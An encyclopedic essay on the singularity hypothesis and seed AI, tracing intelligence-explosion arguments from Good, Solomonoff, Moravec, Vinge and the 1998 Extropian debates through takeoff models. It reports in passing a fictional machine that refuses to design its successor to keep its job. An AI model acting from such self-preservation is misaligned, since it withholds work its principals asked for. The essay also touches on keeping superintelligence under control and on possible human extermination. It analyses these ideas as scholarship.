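# The technological singularity hypothesis and the case for seed AI as its cause

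## What the singularity hypothesis says, and the role of seed AI in it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when machines become far more intelligent than people, and people can no longer foresee or steer the course of human affairs. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that accelerating technology will bring this about. The central argument, which the British statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965, is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they can. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later gave the idea its popular name.

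People who think a singularity is likely, and who act to bring it about in a way that benefits humanity, call themselves Singularitarians. From about 2000, many of them expected a seed AI to cause it. A seed AI is a program built from the start to understand, modify and keep improving itself.

The hypothesis is of practical interest in 2026 because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of designing its successor. If each improvement speeds up the next strongly enough, progress could become too fast for anyone to respond. Otherwise, the companies will have made a large but ordinary gain in productivity.

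### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above, and it has no value at zero. Singularities also appear in general relativity, whose equations predict that gravity becomes infinitely strong at the centre of a black hole. Physicists often read such an infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there.

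Writers on technology borrowed both the infinity and the breakdown. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, meant the breakdown, a point "where our old models must be discarded". Hardly anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but Sandberg (2009) complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then ignore the whole idea as unphysical.

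Some infinities result only from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the hole's outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates had produced it. Ord gives a parallel for AI. If a system's reliability at some set of tasks reaches 100 per cent on a certain date, its average time between failures goes to infinity on that date, even though nothing impossible has happened.

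### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted the usual meanings of "singularity" into three schools in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007). The essay first appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technology helps to make more technology. Change is therefore faster now than 500 years ago, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school's strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

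Vinge's school is called the event horizon school, after the boundary of a black hole from behind which no signal escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on those brains, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present. The strong version adds that nobody can predict anything about that future. The argument is that predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue, so predicting anything a superhuman mind does should require being as intelligent as that mind.

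The third school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, expects an intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so once technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The school's strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a supercritical nuclear chain reaction. It also holds that this process will produce minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

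Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster who extends that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts the strong horizon claim simply by forecasting. The forecaster also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress driven by minds that run at the speed of transistors should be faster than the old curve predicts.

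Even the core claims do not entail one another. Technology could keep accelerating for a long time through human work alone, without any machine ever surpassing its makers. An intelligence explosion could follow a century of slow, steady progress. Machine intelligence could also pass the human level without accelerating. In one of the models Sandberg describes, it rises in a straight line, and people fail to notice until it crosses the narrow range of human abilities. A horizon requires only one step beyond human intelligence, by any means. The strong version of the horizon claim seems overstated, since a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat an amateur.

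Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One, nearly the reverse of the rest, is the moment when growth is fastest and begins to slow down. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) proposed that the core meaning is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. This is the sense in which a seed AI could cause a singularity.

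### Seed AI and the terms around it

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". His message to an internet mailing list, *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it exhausts the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build better hardware quickly, which for Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a later entry on a discussion site that grew up around these ideas, describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds of rewriting, without human help.

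Recursive self-improvement is a broader idea than seed AI. It covers any process in which AI helps to make better AI, which is then better at making the next one. Ord uses the term for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and he includes building an entirely new system as well as editing an old one. A company whose models help its engineers train next year's model therefore has recursive self-improvement in this sense, though it has no seed AI. Evidence about recursive self-improvement in general applies only partly to seed AI.

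Self-improving programs differ in what they improve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed these programs and their limits, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) summarise his classification in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Some programs only change their own code, as certain computer viruses do. In weak self-improvement, a program gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, the program gets better at improving itself, and only this could lead to an intelligence explosion. Zhang and colleagues also describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it may drive, and a singularity as the supposed end state.

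Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. Definitions differ on how large the gap must be. Chalmers suggested a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a lower threshold, a system more capable than large organisations of people. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. Hard and slow takeoffs differ only in speed. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more.

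Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an intelligence explosion is also distinct from a general speed-up of the economy. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy of copied human minds running on computers and found that it might double in size every few months, even though nobody in the model is smarter than the cleverest human alive today.

### Three kinds of growth

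Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. Growth is super-exponential when it eventually overtakes every exponential, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking towards zero. In the extreme case, called a finite-time singularity, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the modelled quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

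The table compares three quantities, each of which takes two years over its first doubling.

| | Exponential | Super-exponential, no singularity | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling takes | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3rd | 2 years | 8 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 2 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 100th doubling ends | after 200 years | after about 10.4 years | just before the end of year 4 |

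In the middle column, the nth doubling takes 2/n years. These times keep shrinking, but their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never exceeds 4, so all the doublings happen within four years. The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first few doublings.

The halving series comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the job of making computers faster. If the AI designers run on the computers they improve, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time they need for the next. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because the designers might get faster without getting more intelligent. If each round also made them 10 per cent more intelligent, both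 speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

No real process would follow the equation that far. Energy is finite, and explosive growth in a finite system usually levels off into an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues expect AI research to follow this pattern but add that nobody knows at what point growth will slow. Ord defends the equations by arguing that they may still describe much of the growth. If the limit lies many orders of magnitude above today's machines, an equation can fail near the limit and still be accurate for most of the growth below it.

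### The five-step argument

The case that seed AI will cause a singularity comes down to five claims:

1. Machines can match humans at designing AI.
2. Such a machine can design a better designer.
3. The gains can be repeated without running out.
4. The rounds come fast enough to look like a break.
5. Software gets there before any other route.

The first three claims imply that superintelligence will arrive at some date. The claim about speed adds that its arrival will be a break in history, and the claim about software adds that seed AI will be the cause. Chalmers makes such arguments conditional on no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention intervening. A successful ban would therefore stop an intelligence explosion without refuting the argument for one.

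Machines can match humans at designing AI only if they can do every part of the job. Besides writing code, researchers choose which questions to pursue and judge whether a result means anything, and a machine that did nine tenths of the work would still have to wait for people to do the rest. Chalmers argued that a match is possible in principle because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. In practice, AI might stop improving at some parts of research before it matches humans. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers it can.

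J. S. Hall, a writer on machine intelligence, observed that if humans can build their intellectual equal, that machine can presumably build its own equal too, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. Good's argument requires a machine that is already somewhat better at design than the people who made it. Such a machine can design things that human designers cannot, and since humans designed the machine itself, those things can include a better machine. Running a human-level system faster, or in thousands of copies, might provide the initial advantage. A succession of AI systems that get better at everything except AI research would be evidence against the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

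Yudkowsky (2013) argues that whether the gains can be repeated depends on how much further improvement each improvement yields when the AI puts it back into the work. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, the process fizzles out. This is what to expect if each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, as it does for many problems in computer science. If each leads to a slightly larger one, AI joins a world economy that has long grown roughly exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually. If each leads to a much larger one, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky supports this last case by pointing out that large gains in intelligence did not take exponentially more selection in human evolution, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons. The gains need to last only until machines are far beyond human level, but a shortage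 of suitable training data, or the limits of a particular kind of chip or algorithm, could end them sooner.

If each round of improvement reliably yielded less than the last, that would be evidence against repetition. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the self-improvement loops tried so far level off quickly, some after a few rounds. This is some evidence, but the best-known cases date from 2023 and 2024 and involve language models that criticise and revise their own answers, which is very different from building a new model. Ord cautions that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, returns measured over a limited stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

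Even large returns produce no break if each round takes ten years, so the generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build, also matters. Yudkowsky's paper uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, purely as an illustration. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

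In AI research, the delays range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of making chips. Ord proves that growth cannot reach a finite-time singularity while the generation time stays above some fixed minimum, no matter how much each round adds. He thinks such a minimum very likely exists. If generation times stayed at many months while AI took over the research, that would be evidence against a hard takeoff. Progress could still be very fast, because a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

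The last claim puts software ahead of other possible causes. Vinge listed computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The last two are forms of intelligence amplification, which makes humans smarter instead of building separate machine minds. Within AI, improvement could come from chips as well as programs. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and the chip-production loop last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, since each round requires only training new models, while chip production has the longest, since it requires new factories. For a seed AI to be the cause, software improvements would have to suffice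 on roughly the hardware that already exists. If better algorithms turn out to need ever larger computers to discover or to run, progress will depend on how fast factories can make chips. And if people reach superintelligence simply by training larger models, one of four pathways that Genewein and colleagues consider, a singularity could happen without a seed AI.

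## The first arguments for an intelligence explosion, 1958–1993

One of the earliest uses of the word "singularity" for the future of technology is in an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, who helped found computer science and died in 1957. In the obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

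Ulam covered the matter in one sentence, straight after a passage on von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science. He did not mention intelligent machines or give any mechanism, and he left unclear which of the two men had used the word "singularity". The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957) show that he wrote his first draft in haste, to meet a deadline. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity does not simply go to infinity but takes almost every possible value again and again. Nobody knows whether either man had the technical meaning in mind. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress and not superhuman minds, which seems right and would make the remark one about accelerating change.

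The argument for an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good. He and his successors up to 1993 argued mainly that a machine as good as its designers can design a better one, that this improvement can be repeated, and that each repetition happens quickly. They said less about whether machines would ever match human designers, or whether software would be the first to do so.

### Good's argument

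Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State in December 1958. IBM published it the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In it, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design an even better one. He argued that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

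Good also predicted in the lecture that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it neared a critical size. The world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers in the meantime, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His premise that machines would not be very useful below a critical size has not held up, since programs that translate, search or play chess became useful long before any machine could do a scientist's work.

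Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could probably be built for many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton, or better, for a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a far more economical and larger one.

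Good (1965) gave the most widely quoted version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

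Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence at double the cost. He offered no evidence for this figure, although it matters a great deal. If an ultraintelligent machine cost a million times as much as an ordinary one, people might never be able to afford to build what he had defined.

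Good also considered an idea from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This is the closest he came to a seed AI, but he suggested it to solve this problem, not as his main proposal.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The benefit to humanity depends on this condition, but the explosion does not. The condition is also odd, because people would already need some reason to trust the machine before relying on it to tell them how to control it. Good left the condition out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

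Good did not think the outcome was safe. Another writer had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Yet he opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a book excerpt on Gizmodo, James Barrat says that people who quote the explosion passage almost always leave out this opening.

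Good's dates were all too early. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He did better on the design, expecting a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel, learned through positive and negative reinforcement, and handled ordinary language with ease. The failed dates suggest he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't weaken his argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after that machine exists.

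### What the inference leaves unproved

Good's argument is fairly secure for the first round of improvement. People built the ultraintelligent machine, and it far surpasses them at design, so it can probably build a better machine than they did. The argument is weaker for the next round, because his premises don't establish how much better the second machine is than the first, or how much harder the third will be to design than the second was.

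Suppose human designers score 100 for design ability and the first machine scores 200. If each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the scores run 200, 250, 275, 287.5 and so on, and never reach 300. Every machine in the series can design a better one, but there is no explosion. If each improvement is instead 1.5 times as large as the one before, the scores run 200, 350, 575, 912.5 and grow without limit. Good's premises fit both series, so an explosion also requires each gain in ability to lead to a large enough further gain.

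Good had seen part of this difficulty in 1962. He allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. In a note he suggested that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might run into insoluble problems of organisation, just as companies and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent, but he preferred explanations that would not apply to a machine, such as that a larger head would make a human top-heavy. He thought there was probably no ceiling. One of the book's editors added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

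Good compared his machine with "any man", but no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of what thousands of them achieve together. It would also need materials, experiments and factories. Greater intelligence may help it use these better but cannot replace them.

In *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky agreed with Sandberg that many people had written down formulas for rapid economic or technological growth, but very few had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. Yudkowsky's own attempt focused on the returns to reinvested intelligence, which separate the two series of scores.

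### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff was the first of these writers to express the feedback in equations. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recounts that he attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. He had also invented a general mathematical theory of prediction. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) distinguished stages that Good had treated as one. One was a machine that solves problems about as well as a person, a later one was a machine equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and the last was a machine many times more capable than that community.

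The early milestones required new ideas. Solomonoff allowed 1 to 50 years for a general theory of problem solving, and he called a machine that could usefully work on improving itself a critical point. Nobody had built one. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had failed to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had not produced good rules of thumb for itself. Reaching the later milestones was mostly a matter of money. Training the first human-level machine would be very expensive, but its memory could be copied into a second one cheaply. Solomonoff thought that ten thousand copies, enough to match the computer science community, might take about ten more years.

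His model starts from there. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equal of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and in the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff assumed that computing costs were halving every four years in 1985. With c = 1, this requires A to be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Costs halve every two years once the community has doubled, and every year once it has doubled again.

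Dividing one equation by the other eliminates x and leaves

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The squared term soon dominates, after which a community twice as large grows about four times as fast. For any positive R, this growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

| Yearly spending, as a share of what it costs to match the human community | Years to infinity, according to Solomonoff |
|---|---|
| 100% (R = 1) | 4.62 |
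| 10% (R = 0.1) | 11.11 |
| 1% (R = 0.01) | 21.51 |

Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. Cutting the spending a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices rather than the budget.

For the middle case, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so the equivalent of ten thousand brains cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut that to $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the artificial community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

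The simpler halving series, in which doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, is sometimes credited to Solomonoff, but it is not in his paper. Hanson quoted it from an essay by Yudkowsky in a mailing-list debate that also included Finney (1998) and Vinge. In Yudkowsky's version, a fixed group of AI researchers gets faster as it improves its chips, whereas Solomonoff's researchers increase in number.

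Both versions rest on strong assumptions. Doubling the research has to double the progress, with no duplicated effort, and the fiftieth doubling has to take no more research than the first. Solomonoff's budget must never run out, and the machines it buys must never wear out. A better chip has to go on sale as soon as someone has designed it, although in practice a chipmaker may need years to build the factory. The infinity depends on that last assumption, since Ord later proved that no process with a fixed minimum time per round can reach infinity.

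Solomonoff identified the steady fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. Radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, had sustained it so far, but for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". In an afterthought, he added that he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a human-level machine by a factor of 3 to 10. But he thought he had probably overestimated the number of machines needed, because the parts of one large machine could share everything, while human scientists share ideas slowly, through speech.

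Hanson thought the history of computing contradicted the assumption about labour. His impression was that the number of people developing computer hardware had risen greatly over the previous half-century, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Yet the doubling time had not shortened in proportion, and he did not think anyone would expect it to halve if the number of people doubled again the next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever, but thought the scenario was too cautious in leaving out gains in the quality of thought.

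Damien Sullivan, another contributor, observed that the loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and could hardly have built current chips without earlier ones. The result had been steady exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. Yudkowsky later made a similar point about tools in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If engineers at the chipmaker Intel had much slower or much faster computers, he expected "not all that much" to change, perhaps a doubling time of nineteen or seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what limited them.

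Human engineers are part of the loop in Sullivan's and Yudkowsky's examples, and the speed of human thought may have limited it. A machine that replaced the engineers would remove that limit. Hanson's objection is more serious because it concerns the number of researchers, and applies whether they are human or artificial. If doubling the human workforce did not halve the doubling time, there is no obvious reason why doubling an artificial one would.

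### Moravec's weaker conditions

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for the minimal assumptions a model of this kind needs to reach a singularity. He used two quantities, the world's knowledge W and its computing power V, and first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = exp(W). If humans add to knowledge at a constant rate, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their power, then V = −1/t, where time t runs from negative values up to zero. This curve rises very slowly at first, could pass for an exponential around t = −1, and reaches infinity at t = 0. It still reaches infinity if humans also add to knowledge at a constant rate.

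Moravec then called his starting assumption "surely too optimistic". Some discoveries multiply each other's effects. A better algorithm, a better processor layout and a smaller transistor can each double the computation, so together they increase it eightfold. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing body of knowledge itself takes computation. So he weakened the link between knowledge and computing power, and found that V = exp(√W) still leads to a singularity. If computing power is merely proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But if computing power grows with the square of knowledge, there is again a singularity. That could happen if more knowledge made each computer more powerful and also increased the number of computers.

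The boundary turned out to lie very close to simple proportionality. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, studied the equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1. The solution is

x(t) = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, an exponent of 1.1 means n = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 means n = 100. Any exponent above 1 therefore produces a singularity, but as the exponent gets closer to 1 the date recedes. Take a quantity that doubles every two years at the start. With an exponent of 2 it becomes infinite in about 2.9 years, with 1.1 in about 29 years, and with 1.01 in about 290 years. A singularity three centuries away would hardly matter, since something else would change the growth rate long before. Moravec also found a narrow zone between the two cases. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives an exponential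 of an exponential, which outruns every ordinary exponential and yet stays finite on every date.

Moravec weakened only the link from knowledge to computing power. He kept the assumption that research output is proportional to computing power. Finney challenged that assumption in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list exchange. He expected diminishing returns, and "friction" in coordinating ever more computers and people. Diminishing returns can remove the singularity. Suppose that computing power grows with the square of knowledge, but research output grows only with the square root of computing power. Research output is then proportional to knowledge, so knowledge grows exponentially instead of reaching a singularity. Another participant replied that the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

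So the equations show that a singularity does not need the extravagant assumptions Solomonoff and Moravec began with. It does depend on whether the real exponents are large enough, and neither man measured them. The equations also do not describe minds that get better at thinking. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models that count computing power as research labour describe a labour explosion, which may be a lower bound on what could happen, but do not model Good's intelligence explosion.

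### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote fiction, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract of the original version, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asks whether people can avoid this or at least guide it.

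Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between brains and computers, and biology. Having several routes gave him a further reason for confidence, because only one has to work. None of them requires a program that rewrites itself, and he thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than pure AI.

Vinge's reason for expecting a runaway differs from Good's. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out actions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. He also argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress, and saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still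 more intelligent minds even sooner. This last step repeats Good's inference and has the same gap.

To avoid the vagueness of earlier forecasts, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, that window has four years left. He based the dates on the steady improvement of hardware, although he expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after computers had well overtaken the brain in raw power. Experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about when that would happen. A minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years to parity. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could put machines ten orders of magnitude behind. If computing power doubles every two years,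 a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years, while ten orders of magnitude take about 66, well past 2030.

Vinge thought the singularity might never happen if either that second minority or the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers kept raising total computing power by running many processors side by side.

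Vinge (2005) raised doubts about software rather than hardware. In a conference talk, he imagined a law under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the computing power it runs on. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would yield only linear progress in software. The signs would be failures of large software projects, falling demand for faster hardware, and software too weak to support radical hardware research. He concluded that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely future short of a catastrophe.

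Vinge's most distinctive claim was that superhuman intelligence would make the future hard to predict. Science-fiction writers, whose job was to work out what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable changes millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now placed them soon. To explain why the changes would be unknowable, Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight, and he thought the gap between people and a strongly superhuman mind would be similarly profound. He expected the best guesses about the future to come from thinking about strongly superhuman minds.

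The early arguments for a singularity therefore rely on different kinds of superhumanity. Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations describe researchers becoming more numerous or faster, which is at most weak superhumanity, but the claim that an opaque wall blocks prediction depends mainly on strong superhumanity. Solomonoff even expected prediction to improve. He thought very intelligent machines would explain new technologies to people and forecast the results of social policies, though with limits, such as when a forecast changes what people do.

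### The 1998 debate on prediction

In September 1998 members of the Extropians mailing list, enthusiasts for radical technology, debated Vinge's claims. Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged the popular analogy that people can no more understand superhuman minds than an insect can understand human society. He replied that insects probably understand nothing at all, so the fair question is whether their built-in model of the world works on humans. Often it does. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive among people without predicting anything else about them. People might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that they can describe in their own terms. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from the principles of selection and evolution might be an example.

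The reply refutes the claim that nobody can predict anything, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A cockroach's model of humans includes nothing about insecticide, and the predictions people can still make might likewise leave out the events that matter most.

Vinge had suggested that faster simulation would make progress look almost vertical to humans. Hanson answered that the rate of progress had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years though human brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney thought that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower to show an effect. Hanson replied that even if they came to dominate it, growth at the pace of computing would mean a doubling about every two years, which might not be the runaway that Vinge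 described. It would still be an enormous change. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, a paper from the same year, Hanson put the recent doubling time of consumption per person at roughly 35 years.

In his answer, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left open what the world would be like afterwards, and said that he liked to speculate about it himself. Hanson, who had looked for a definite theory, gave up in mock surrender and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. "Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than that the future is an opaque wall, and nothing in Finney's or Hanson's posts contradicts it.

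Vinge disagreed with another contributor's suggestion that the singularity was only a horizon, which recedes as people advance towards it. He expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that people would still be the same people afterwards in any ordinary sense. He wrote that an embryo becomes a child, but that it would be strange to describe this as the embryo moving its horizon.

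Vinge also ranked four possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning great numbers of small networked devices. The second most likely was no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle takeoff in which humanity and its machines gradually form a single superorganism. Vinge thought AI research had a high chance of producing a hard takeoff if it succeeded, but he did not include it in the ranking.

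## Why Singularitarians chose seed AI over other routes, 1996–2002

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence and thought that improving people was probably easier than building AI. The people who called themselves Singularitarians around 2000 disagreed. They chose seed AI and founded an institute to write one. Their reasons mainly concern the claim that software would reach superhuman intelligence before any other route, and partly how quickly the rounds of improvement would come.

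### From believer to activist

Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity". This definition required only an opinion about the future. Yudkowsky later asked Potts for the word because he wanted to build a movement. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to bring it about.

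He treated activism as a matter of degree. Helping when an occasion arose scored 25 per cent, looking for occasions 50, and planning to create them 80. He also required a Singularitarian to think of the singularity as a natural event that technology produces, and said that anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. The singularity also had to be for everyone, which excluded a person who wanted to be the first human mind copied into a computer and to leave the rest of humanity behind. Someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could still qualify, as long as they expected to die too.

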